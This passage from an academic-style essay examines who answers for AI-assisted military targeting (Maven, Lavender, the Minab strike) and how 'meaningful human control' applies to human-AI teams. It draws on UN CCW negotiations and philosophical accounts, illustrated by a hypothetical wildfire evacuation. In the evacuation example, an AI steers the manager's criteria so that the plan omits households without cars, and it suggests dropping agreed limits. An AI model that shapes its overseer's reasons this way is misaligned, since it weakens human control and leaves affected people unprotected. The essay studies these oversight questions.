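An engineer at Palantir can alter what Maven recommends, but she can't order a strike, forbid one or arrest the officer who launched it. The *Čelebići* judges considered the somewhat similar position of Zejnil Delalić, who had helped to supply and coordinate Bosnian forces in the area of the camp and had considerable influence there. They acquitted him because command responsibility required effective control, not just influence, and he had no authority over the camp's guards.

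Scharf and Bazzy can reply that Delalić had no control over the people who committed the crimes, whereas a developer controls the AI system. She may have written the rule that classified a doubtful building as a target. If the system counts as a subordinate, she looks like its superior. Being a civilian doesn't rule her out, because civilians can be superiors too.

This reply depends on the fiction that the machine is a subordinate, and even then it applies only while the developer is building the system and controls it. After delivery, the military chooses the data, sets the threshold and decides how long a reviewer may spend on each target, and it might not tell her anything about its operations. A commander has to be able to prevent crimes when they are about to happen, and by then the developer often can't. If her company keeps running the software during the war, sees the errors and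 can shut it down, she would have real control over the system, but still none over the officers who use it.

A procurement officer has even less control. He can demand tests before the purchase and refuse to buy a system that fails them, but he usually has no power once he has signed the contract.

A developer who learns that her system confuses schools with barracks, and hides this to win a contract, still deserves severe blame. She might be complicit in later attacks, or liable for fraud or negligence. But calling her a commander would be misleading, because the word implies that she could have stopped the attack. If everyone who influenced a strike were its commander, an actual commander could also point to a dozen others who were supposedly in charge.

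### Answering for the operators instead

Holding commanders liable for the human operators under them is simpler. Analysts and targeting officers are ordinary subordinates who can commit crimes, receive orders and be punished, so courts would not need a new theory to apply Article 28 or its customary equivalent.

This approach is promising for Gaza. Suppose an analyst approves Lavender's targets after 20 seconds each, aware that many are wrong and not caring which. If recklessness is enough for a war crime, and some of her approvals lead to attacks on civilians, she may have committed one. Her commander knew or should have known how fast she was working, particularly if he set the pace, and he could have ordered longer reviews. He would answer for her conduct and his own, and the argument doesn't require treating Lavender as a soldier. The AI still matters, because its error rate is evidence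 of what both ought to have known, and automation bias is a well-known danger that he should have guarded against.

The approach also usefully combines two mental standards. The analyst must have been at least reckless, while the commander need only have failed to notice what he should have noticed. However, the argument may fail under the ICC's rules. If attacking civilians requires intent, the reckless analyst has committed no crime, so her commander cannot be liable for negligently failing to notice one.

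According to The Decoder, the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the databases that the military uses for targeting. Its analysts don't work for Central Command, so Admiral Cooper could not have disciplined them for leaving a record unchanged. He did control his own targeting staff, who could have checked the record against a recent image, so a case against him or his deputies would have to start with that staff. A prosecutor would need to show that someone on the staff was reckless, that the superior should have known it, and, after *Bemba*, that he had a realistic measure available and did not take it. The public evidence is not enough to show that anyone on the staff was reckless.

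American military law offers a lesser charge, dereliction of duty. Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a service member can be guilty of it through simple carelessness, even if no subordinate committed a crime. An officer who had a duty to make sure that someone checked the targets, and didn't, could be convicted without any argument about a machine's mental state. The maximum penalties are light for a strike that killed more than 150 people. That is a reason to consider a more serious offence for commanders whose neglect leads to deaths on this scale, but it doesn't justify misdescribing the neglect.

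### Heller and Bo on the accountability gap

An accountability gap exists whether or not a machine is involved, so if no one is guilty of a crime for what happened at Minab, the AI may not be the reason. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly. Real soldiers are frightened, tired and biased. They often kill civilians through honest mistakes and are seldom convicted for it.

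Marta Bo, another scholar of international criminal law, is more worried about what machines add. Her *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021) examines the war crime of attacking civilians. People who use autonomous weapons usually do not want to hit civilians but may accept the risk of doing so. If the crime requires intent, people who take that risk are not guilty of it. Because users of autonomous weapons typically take this kind of risk, a weakness in the law that used to matter in some cases could come to matter in most.

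Heller and Bo were writing mainly about weapons that select their own targets, whereas an officer presumably approved the strike on Minab. Their disagreement still applies, and there is a very close precedent for Heller's position. In May 1999, with no AI involved, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had been looking for a Yugoslav arms agency, and its maps and databases did not show that the embassy had moved to the site a few years earlier. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Lawyers advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor recommended against an investigation, partly because senior leaders had received wrong information from another agency. Much the same could be said for the commanders in the Minab case.

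So AI did not create this gap, and banning Maven would not close it. But Heller's argument is about the proportion of mistakes for which somebody can be convicted, and the number of mistakes also matters. Suppose a military without AI attacks 100 targets in a week, two of them wrongly, and nobody is guilty in either case. With AI, it attacks 1,000 and makes mistakes at the same rate. The law is no worse at punishing any given mistake, but nobody answers for 20 mistaken strikes instead of two. Gospel's increase from tens of targets a year to hundreds a day was far more than tenfold. Bo is right to be worried, even if each case looks like one lawyers have seen before.

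AI may eventually help narrow the gap as well. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and more becomes feasible as checking gets easier. In 1999 an officer could plausibly say there was no time to recheck every address, but that will be much harder to say with software that can compare ten years of satellite images in a minute. An officer who knows the software is available and decides not to run it is closer to being reckless than anyone was in the Belgrade strike.

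## Meaningful human control: does it fit people and AI working as a team?

Suppose the officer who approved the strike on Minab had only a few seconds and a record that nobody had updated. She made the final decision, but few people would say she controlled it. She would have lacked what campaigners against autonomous weapons call "meaningful human control", which means controlling a system well enough to be responsible for what it does. The campaigners had in mind machines that choose and attack targets by themselves. Philosophers and engineers have since applied the idea to cars, hospitals and office software. People there often make plans with an AI instead of watching over one, so the idea may not fit these cases.

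### From a campaign to a UN text

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, when it called for a legal requirement of meaningful human control over individual attacks. It argued from two extreme cases. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. But someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts her to, with no idea what is happening, isn't in control either, and Article 36 included the word "meaningful" to exclude such cases.

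The word was also vague enough for many governments to support it without agreeing on what it required. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive. Since 2014 diplomats have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block any agreement. Their wording has kept changing:

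| Date | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2013, Article 36's campaign | "meaningful human control" |
| July 2024, UN draft | "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" |
| November 2024, UN draft | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" |
| December 2025, UN draft | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| September 2026, the chair's description of the adopted report | "control and human judgment" |

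The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, used the last of these phrases at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Taken literally, the phrase leaves open whether the control has to be human.

The legal force of the requirement has changed more than its wording. The November 2024 draft would have prohibited weapons that operate without such control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025) by the UN's group of governmental experts on these weapons (GGE on LAWS), contains no such ban. Under that draft, human judgement and control is "needed" to comply with international law, and states "should" ensure it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 14 No. 1* notes that the chair had also moved the requirement from the part about existing law to the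 part about duties specific to these weapons.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the wording created no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control", according to an automatically generated United Nations transcript. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had made late and partly fundamental changes.

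On November 21 the treaty's members agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Three days earlier, in the title of a statement, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" (ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, 2026), so the old phrase is still used outside the drafts.

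Any rules that follow from the adopted report may have little to do with joint decisions. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the report covers systems that can identify, select and attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". An officer who approves each of Maven's recommendations does intervene, even if she takes three seconds. A sentence in the July 2024 draft would also have covered weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation. In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the organisation Article 36 welcomed that sentence as a guard against loopholes, but it was gone by December 2025.

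In another respect, the definition is very broad. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out on EJIL: Talk! that any sensor or program that can feed information to such a weapon might count as part of it. Software like Maven could then fall under the rules when it passes a target to a weapon that fires by itself, but not when it passes the same target to a person.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives the most influential philosophical account, which is broader than the UN's. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions. On that theory, a person controls an action only if whatever produces it recognises reasons fairly regularly and acts on them at least some of the time. A severe addict may have excellent reasons to stop taking a drug,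 but none of them affects what she does, so she lacks control. The paper applies a similar test to whole systems of people, machines and institutions.

Imagine a wildfire is approaching a town of 4,000 households, 240 of which have no car. The county's emergency manager has an AI system that helps plan evacuations. To be under meaningful human control, the system has to meet two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the wind turns towards the school, that is a reason to move the children first, and the plan should change accordingly.

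The tracing condition requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to understand what it can do and how it might affect people. The same person must also understand that others could rightly hold her responsible for those effects. A trainee who is alone on duty and thinks the AI is in charge doesn't meet this condition, but the official who tested and installed the system might.

Diplomats have been debating an idea close to tracing, though they don't use the word. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) to the deletion of a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable and explainable to those responsible for its use. By August the draft again contained requirements of this kind, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).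 Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully accountable without meaningful human control, and that users' "functional understanding" of a weapon is a key part of such control.

### What is the control for?

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp treats "meaningful human control" as a term of art whose meaning depends on what we want to use it for. He wants to use it to avoid responsibility gaps, so he says a person has meaningful control over a system if she has the kind of control that makes her morally responsible for what it does.

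This affects which reasons the system should track. Say the manager believes the northern road is open, but a fallen tree has blocked it. A system that tracks her belief sends cars north, while one that tracks the facts sends them south. Veluwenkamp argues that the system has to track good reasons, meaning the facts that count for or against an action, whereas other philosophers had often described tracking in terms of people's intentions and plans. An addict also acts on beliefs and desires, but she lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

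On some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, good reasons are the same for everyone. The danger to the 240 households is then as much a reason for a stranger on another continent as for the manager or the software company. A system that responds to that danger tracks everyone's reasons, so we can't use the tracking condition to identify who is responsible. Veluwenkamp concludes that the account is incompatible with such theories. Anyone who holds one of them would have to rely on tracing to identify the responsible person.

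Veluwenkamp has also argued, with Frank Hindriks, that talk of responsibility gaps distracts from "control gaps", which arise when a machine acts without the control that morality requires. Control can matter for both safety and responsibility, but securing one doesn't always secure the other. A senior officer who signs the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens propose ensures that somebody will answer for a robot, but doesn't make the robot any safer. A thoroughly tested evacuation system might be very safe even though nobody would be to blame for its rare failures. For people in the wildfire's path, a good plan matters more than having someone to blame, but if the plan fails they will also want someone to answer for it.

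### A veto, advice and a shared plan

An AI's decisions can track good reasons without a human veto, and adding a veto doesn't guarantee that they will. Suppose the county's AI sends out evacuation orders by itself, and the manager has 60 seconds to cancel each one. If the system is well designed, its orders track good reasons even when she is away from her desk. If it is badly designed, her veto helps only with mistakes she can spot in a minute.

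The manager knows that people will blame her if an order goes wrong. But unless she can tell a bad order from a good one, she doesn't understand the system well enough to meet the tracing condition. The official who spent months testing the system may meet the condition instead, although he is unknown outside the county.

If the system only ranks neighbourhoods by danger and the manager issues the orders, she can bring in reasons of her own, such as a bridge on the recommended route that can't carry buses. But if she follows the ranking nearly every time, as German banks followed SCHUFA's scores, the reasons the designers built into it determine who leaves first. Tracing is easier than with a veto because nobody receives an order until she acts, so she can hardly think the decision belongs to someone else. She still has to know where the ranking tends to go wrong.

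When the manager and the AI work out the plan together, tracking seems to improve again. Anything she mentions can change the routes, the order of departure or even the goal, long before she could have vetoed the plan. She also learns the reasons behind it. However, an AI that responds to her reasons can also change them, and she and the AI may each understand only part of the resulting plan.

### When the AI shapes the reasons

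The manager begins by saying she wants everyone out within four hours. The AI points out that traffic jams are the main danger and suggests judging each plan by how quickly vehicles clear the last junction out of town. She takes this sensible advice. They spend 40 minutes staggering the departures, and the final plan gets every vehicle out in three hours. The plan is excellent by the measure she and the AI agreed on, but it makes no provision for the 240 households without cars.

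For most of that conversation, the plan responded to every reason she gave. But the AI had suggested the measure behind those reasons, so the plan was partly tracking the AI's own suggestion. If this were enough for control, an AI could always meet the condition by persuading its partner to want whatever it was about to propose.

Veluwenkamp's version of tracking avoids the circularity. The households without cars are a good reason to send buses, whether or not the manager still has them in mind, so the plan fails the tracking condition. That is the right result, but neither partner noticed the failure, and the county may not discover it until the fire arrives.

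Good reasons also help less when the facts don't settle what matters. Whether to let farmers stay with their animals, for example, depends on how the manager weighs the farmers' freedom against their safety and the safety of the firefighters who might have to go back for them. If the AI has influenced how she weighs these things, there may be no independently correct answer to compare with hers.

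A defender of tracking can reply that people shape each other's reasons all the time. An experienced deputy might have suggested the same measure, and we would say that the manager had taken advice, not that she had lost control. So influence alone can't be the problem. Her control depends more on whether she can still bring in a reason that the AI did not offer. If she mentions the nursing home after 40 minutes and the AI adds buses, the plan still responds to her. If the AI answers that the home's only minibus is already in the count, and she is too absorbed in the traffic figures to object, she has lost some control over the plan.

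Also, a deputy influences one manager, whereas a popular AI system might suggest the same measure to hundreds of counties, and they would all overlook the same people.

The obvious remedy is to draw some reasons from outside the conversation, so that the tracking condition can be applied to reasons the AI hasn't already influenced. Before the conversation starts, the manager could write down what any plan must achieve, much as a radiologist can record an opinion before seeing the AI's. Or a colleague who took no part could read the finished plan and look for people it leaves out.

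### When each partner understands a part

Suppose the manager does remember the households without cars, and the plan now includes buses and still takes three hours. She knows the town well but not the AI's traffic model. An engineer at the software company knows that the model assumes clear air and that smoke can cut drivers' speed by a third, but he has never heard of the town. At two-thirds of the normal speed, a three-hour evacuation takes four and a half hours, and the manager has only four. Together they know enough to see that the plan is dangerous, but neither of them sees it because each has only part of the information.

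Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person who understands the system and its possible effects. This requirement is too demanding if read strictly. No person on a human-AI team would qualify, and the AI can't take that role because it can't be held responsible. But the same reading would also put airliners out of human control, and we don't conclude that, even though no single person understands every part of one.

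The condition would be too weak if several people could meet it between them, with the engineer contributing his knowledge of the model and the manager her knowledge of the town. The smoky evacuation would then count as properly controlled, and so would the lending at the bank where the complaints team and the risk team each knew half of what was wrong.

A better version would require someone to understand how the parts fit together. The manager needs to know that the three-hour estimate assumes clear air, and whom to call if the air isn't clear. The company could put both on her screen in one sentence, and she wouldn't need to know how the traffic model works. Levent Alpöge had this kind of understanding of the Riemann proof before he had mastered the mathematics, because he knew what Lean had checked and what it hadn't.

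If the company knew about the smoke and did not mention it, the company bears most of the blame for a late evacuation. If the warning was on the screen and the manager ignored it, she is to blame. If nobody had ever tested the model in smoke, whoever should have ordered the test is at fault, which could be the company, the county or both.

### Does anyone have to be watching?

Meaningful human control does not require anyone to supervise the system from moment to moment, so its defenders have a good reply to the charge that it suits only supervisors. Neither of its conditions, tracking and tracing, requires an off switch, an approval step or a person at a screen. Designers can satisfy the tracking condition years in advance, and one of them may be the person who satisfies the tracing condition.

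Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed this point in 2020 by placing reasons on a scale from near to distant. When a car steers right, a near reason might be the driver's intention to leave the motorway, and a distant reason might be her plan to get home safely. A system can respond to distant reasons without waiting for instructions about near ones. So the AI can reject every route the manager suggests and still be under her control, as long as the plan serves her aim of getting everyone out.

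This reply shows that working as partners does not automatically mean losing control. It also helps with the circularity problem, because people usually have their distant aims before a conversation begins. The manager already wanted to save the whole town when the AI first mentioned traffic, and the plan without buses fails that aim even though it meets the measure she later accepted.

But distant aims leave much undecided. "Get everyone out safely" doesn't settle who goes first, or how much risk a bus driver should take for the last family. A partner that helps settle these questions has a real influence on the decision, even if it never changes the aim itself.

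The reply also weakens the link between control and particular people. If the system tracks the county's aims and a designer satisfies tracing, the whole arrangement is under meaningful human control, even if the manager has no real influence over it. That could be the right result, but it would be wrong to infer that the manager controls the system and then blame her for the outcome. Doing so would again make the person nearest to the failure what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

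### Control through teamwork

Some researchers would replace the supervisory model of human control instead of reinterpreting it. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) review this older approach, in which a human supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors its work, steps in when necessary and learns from the result. Engineers have often paired it with a scale of ten levels of automation. The scale runs from the human doing everything until the computer carries out the decision, to the computer doing everything and deciding whether to tell anyone. None of the levels describes a human and a computer taking turns revising a plan.

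Tsamados and colleagues find four weaknesses in this approach. Supervisors lose track of what is going on, and their skills decline as they do less. A fixed division of tasks stops making sense when circumstances change. People trust a system more the longer it has worked well. Those in charge tend to concentrate on technical performance and neglect other kinds of risk. One of the paper's examples is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which has a history of friendly fire and of detecting "ghost targets". An Army investigation found unclear procedures and operators who commonly lost track of what was in the air.

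With a conversational model, by contrast, the operator gives instructions all the time, so her intervention is no longer an exception. Tsamados and colleagues therefore argue that we should understand control as something people and AI systems produce together. This describes the evacuation planning much better than the relationship between a boss and a subordinate, because neither the manager, who noticed the bridge, nor the AI, which identified the traffic, would have made a good plan alone.

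It is less clear who is responsible when such a team leaves 240 households behind. If the team produces control together, the failure belongs to the team too, but the AI can't be held responsible. That would be true even if the manager and the AI shared an intention in Bratman's sense. We would have to ask what each person knew and could have done. The manager is to blame if she should have noticed who was missing. The company is to blame if its tests had shown that the AI tends to count vehicles instead of people. We can use the teamwork account to work out how to keep control, but we need the ordinary conditions for blame to assign responsibility after control is lost.

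In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) make the related criticism that Tsamados and colleagues concentrate on live control, even though it is often impossible, and neglect oversight. They use "control" for what people do before or during a system's use to prevent failures, and "oversight" for reviewing it afterwards or governing it from above.

Manheim and Homewood also describe a factory where machines make a product and a person rejects faulty items. We can regard the inspector as overseeing the production line from outside, or as part of a larger system. They think managers may choose either description as long as they make clear how the supervision works.

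The choice is harder for the manager and the AI, because the manager helped make the plan and can't inspect it as an outsider. She is more like a machine operator than an inspector, so someone else has to inspect the plan. The duties of commanders over their troops, and of lenders under the EU's AI Act, also assume that the person checking the work stands apart from it.

### Agency spread across a network

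A more radical idea is to stop looking for a controller and treat the whole network of people and machines as the agent. In a 1995 example from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, airline pilots preparing to land set small markers around the speed dial to show the speeds at which they should change the flaps. The crew doesn't have to keep these speeds in mind, and Hutchins described the cockpit as a whole as remembering them. One could similarly say that the county's emergency office, with its maps, staff and software, planned the evacuation.

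Luciano Floridi, who also worked on the teamwork account, proposed a way to assign responsibility in such networks in 2016. Many small actions that are harmless in themselves can combine into a serious harm. Floridi would hold everyone whose actions contributed to the harm fully responsible, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to excuse them. He models this on strict liability.

In the evacuation, the manager, the engineer, the official who bought the software and the firm that supplied the traffic data would all be responsible. None of them could avoid responsibility by blaming the others, and all of them would have a reason to look for weak points in advance. The proposal also avoids the pie model.

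As an account of blame, though, the proposal is much too harsh. A data firm that supplied accurate traffic counts has done nothing wrong, even if its figures contributed to the AI leaving out people who don't drive. The proposal makes better sense for answerability and for the duty to prevent a repeat. All of these people owe the stranded families an explanation and should help repair the system.

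### Patterns for dividing the work

Engineers need something more practical, and some have borrowed the idea of design patterns from architecture and software design. A team design pattern is a reusable template for dividing work between people and AI. It specifies who does what, when one partner must hand a task to the other, and what the advantages and risks are. Jurriaan van Diggelen, Mark Neerincx and other Dutch researchers have developed such patterns, including some for medical teams that decide which patients to treat first.

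The county might adopt a pattern in which the AI designs routes but only the manager decides whom to put first. Whenever a proposal would make one group wait longer than another, the AI must stop and ask her. This makes it much easier to tell who is responsible. If the AI asked and she agreed to leave the households without cars until last, the decision was hers. If it should have asked and didn't, the company has to explain why its product failed to follow the pattern.

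The actual case is more awkward because the AI did ask the manager whether to judge plans by the movement of vehicles, but it presented this as a technical question, and she took it for one. The pattern reserved moral decisions for her, but neither partner recognised that this was one. Responsibility then falls partly on whoever wrote or chose the pattern, if they could have predicted that a choice of measure can leave people out. This resembles the second-order responsibility of Jiang and Naumov's conference chair.

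Patterns suit jobs that people do repeatedly, because designers can learn from earlier mistakes which choices need a human. A hospital that sorts patients every day can improve its pattern each month, but a county that evacuates a town once in 20 years has far fewer chances to improve.

### Limits set in advance

Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher who writes about the ethics of war, takes the position furthest from supervision. He holds that people can control a system by setting limits beforehand, with nobody overseeing it while it runs. Much of the GGE on LAWS draft takes a similar approach, under which states should restrict the types of target a weapon can attack, the area and time in which it operates, and the number of attacks it can make by itself. Turkey's statement about constant control also fits this view, since it accepts autonomous functions within limits a human has already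 authorised.

Limits could have saved the evacuation. Suppose the county had ruled that no plan is complete until every household has a seat in some vehicle. Software could have checked this and rejected the plan, even if the manager was happy with it. Such a limit also avoids the circularity in tracking, because the county would have adopted it before the AI could influence anyone's reasons.

If the system breaks a limit, the company that built it or the people who configured it are accountable. If the system stays within the limits and still causes harm, the people who set the limits are to blame if they made them carelessly loose. If they took reasonable care and nobody could have expected the harm, there may be nobody to blame.

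Manheim and Homewood explain that prior limits are enough by themselves only if people define in advance every situation in which the limits should apply. That is feasible for a fuel pump, but hardly for a system that operates in changing conditions. The manager and the AI are talking because she doesn't yet know what the plan will have to deal with.

A human and an AI can also gradually weaken limits as they talk. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly "without human intervention". That is a sensible safeguard against a machine that rewrites its own orders, but it doesn't help when the AI suggests dropping a limit and the manager agrees, because a human has then intervened. For a team, it would be better if someone outside the conversation had to approve the change after hearing the arguments for both keeping and dropping the limit.

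### What carries over to a team

Much of the tracing condition still applies to a team. Someone has to understand what the AI can do and know that others may hold her responsible. She has to know which assumptions connect the partners' contributions, who has checked them and what nobody has checked, but she doesn't have to understand everything that either partner contributes. Since no manager can work this out in the middle of an emergency, the organisation has to tell her. If it doesn't, it can't fairly hold her responsible for the whole plan.

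Tracking should still require the plan to respond to good reasons. The requirement that the plan respond to the reasons the human partner currently has needs replacing, because the AI may have given the human those reasons. Teams need some reasons that they can't persuade themselves to abandon, which can come from limits set in advance, aims recorded beforehand or a reviewer who took no part in the decision. The review doesn't have to happen while the team is working, and it should be quick enough not to delay an urgent decision.

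A manager who discovers that smoke has slowed the traffic must still be able to halt the departures. But when a person and an AI plan together, the power to stop the AI doesn't prove that the person is in control. Her control over a joint plan depends mostly on what she could contribute to it and what she could still question at the end. She could have cancelled the evacuation at any moment, but that power would not have helped the 240 households, because by then she thought the plan was a good one.
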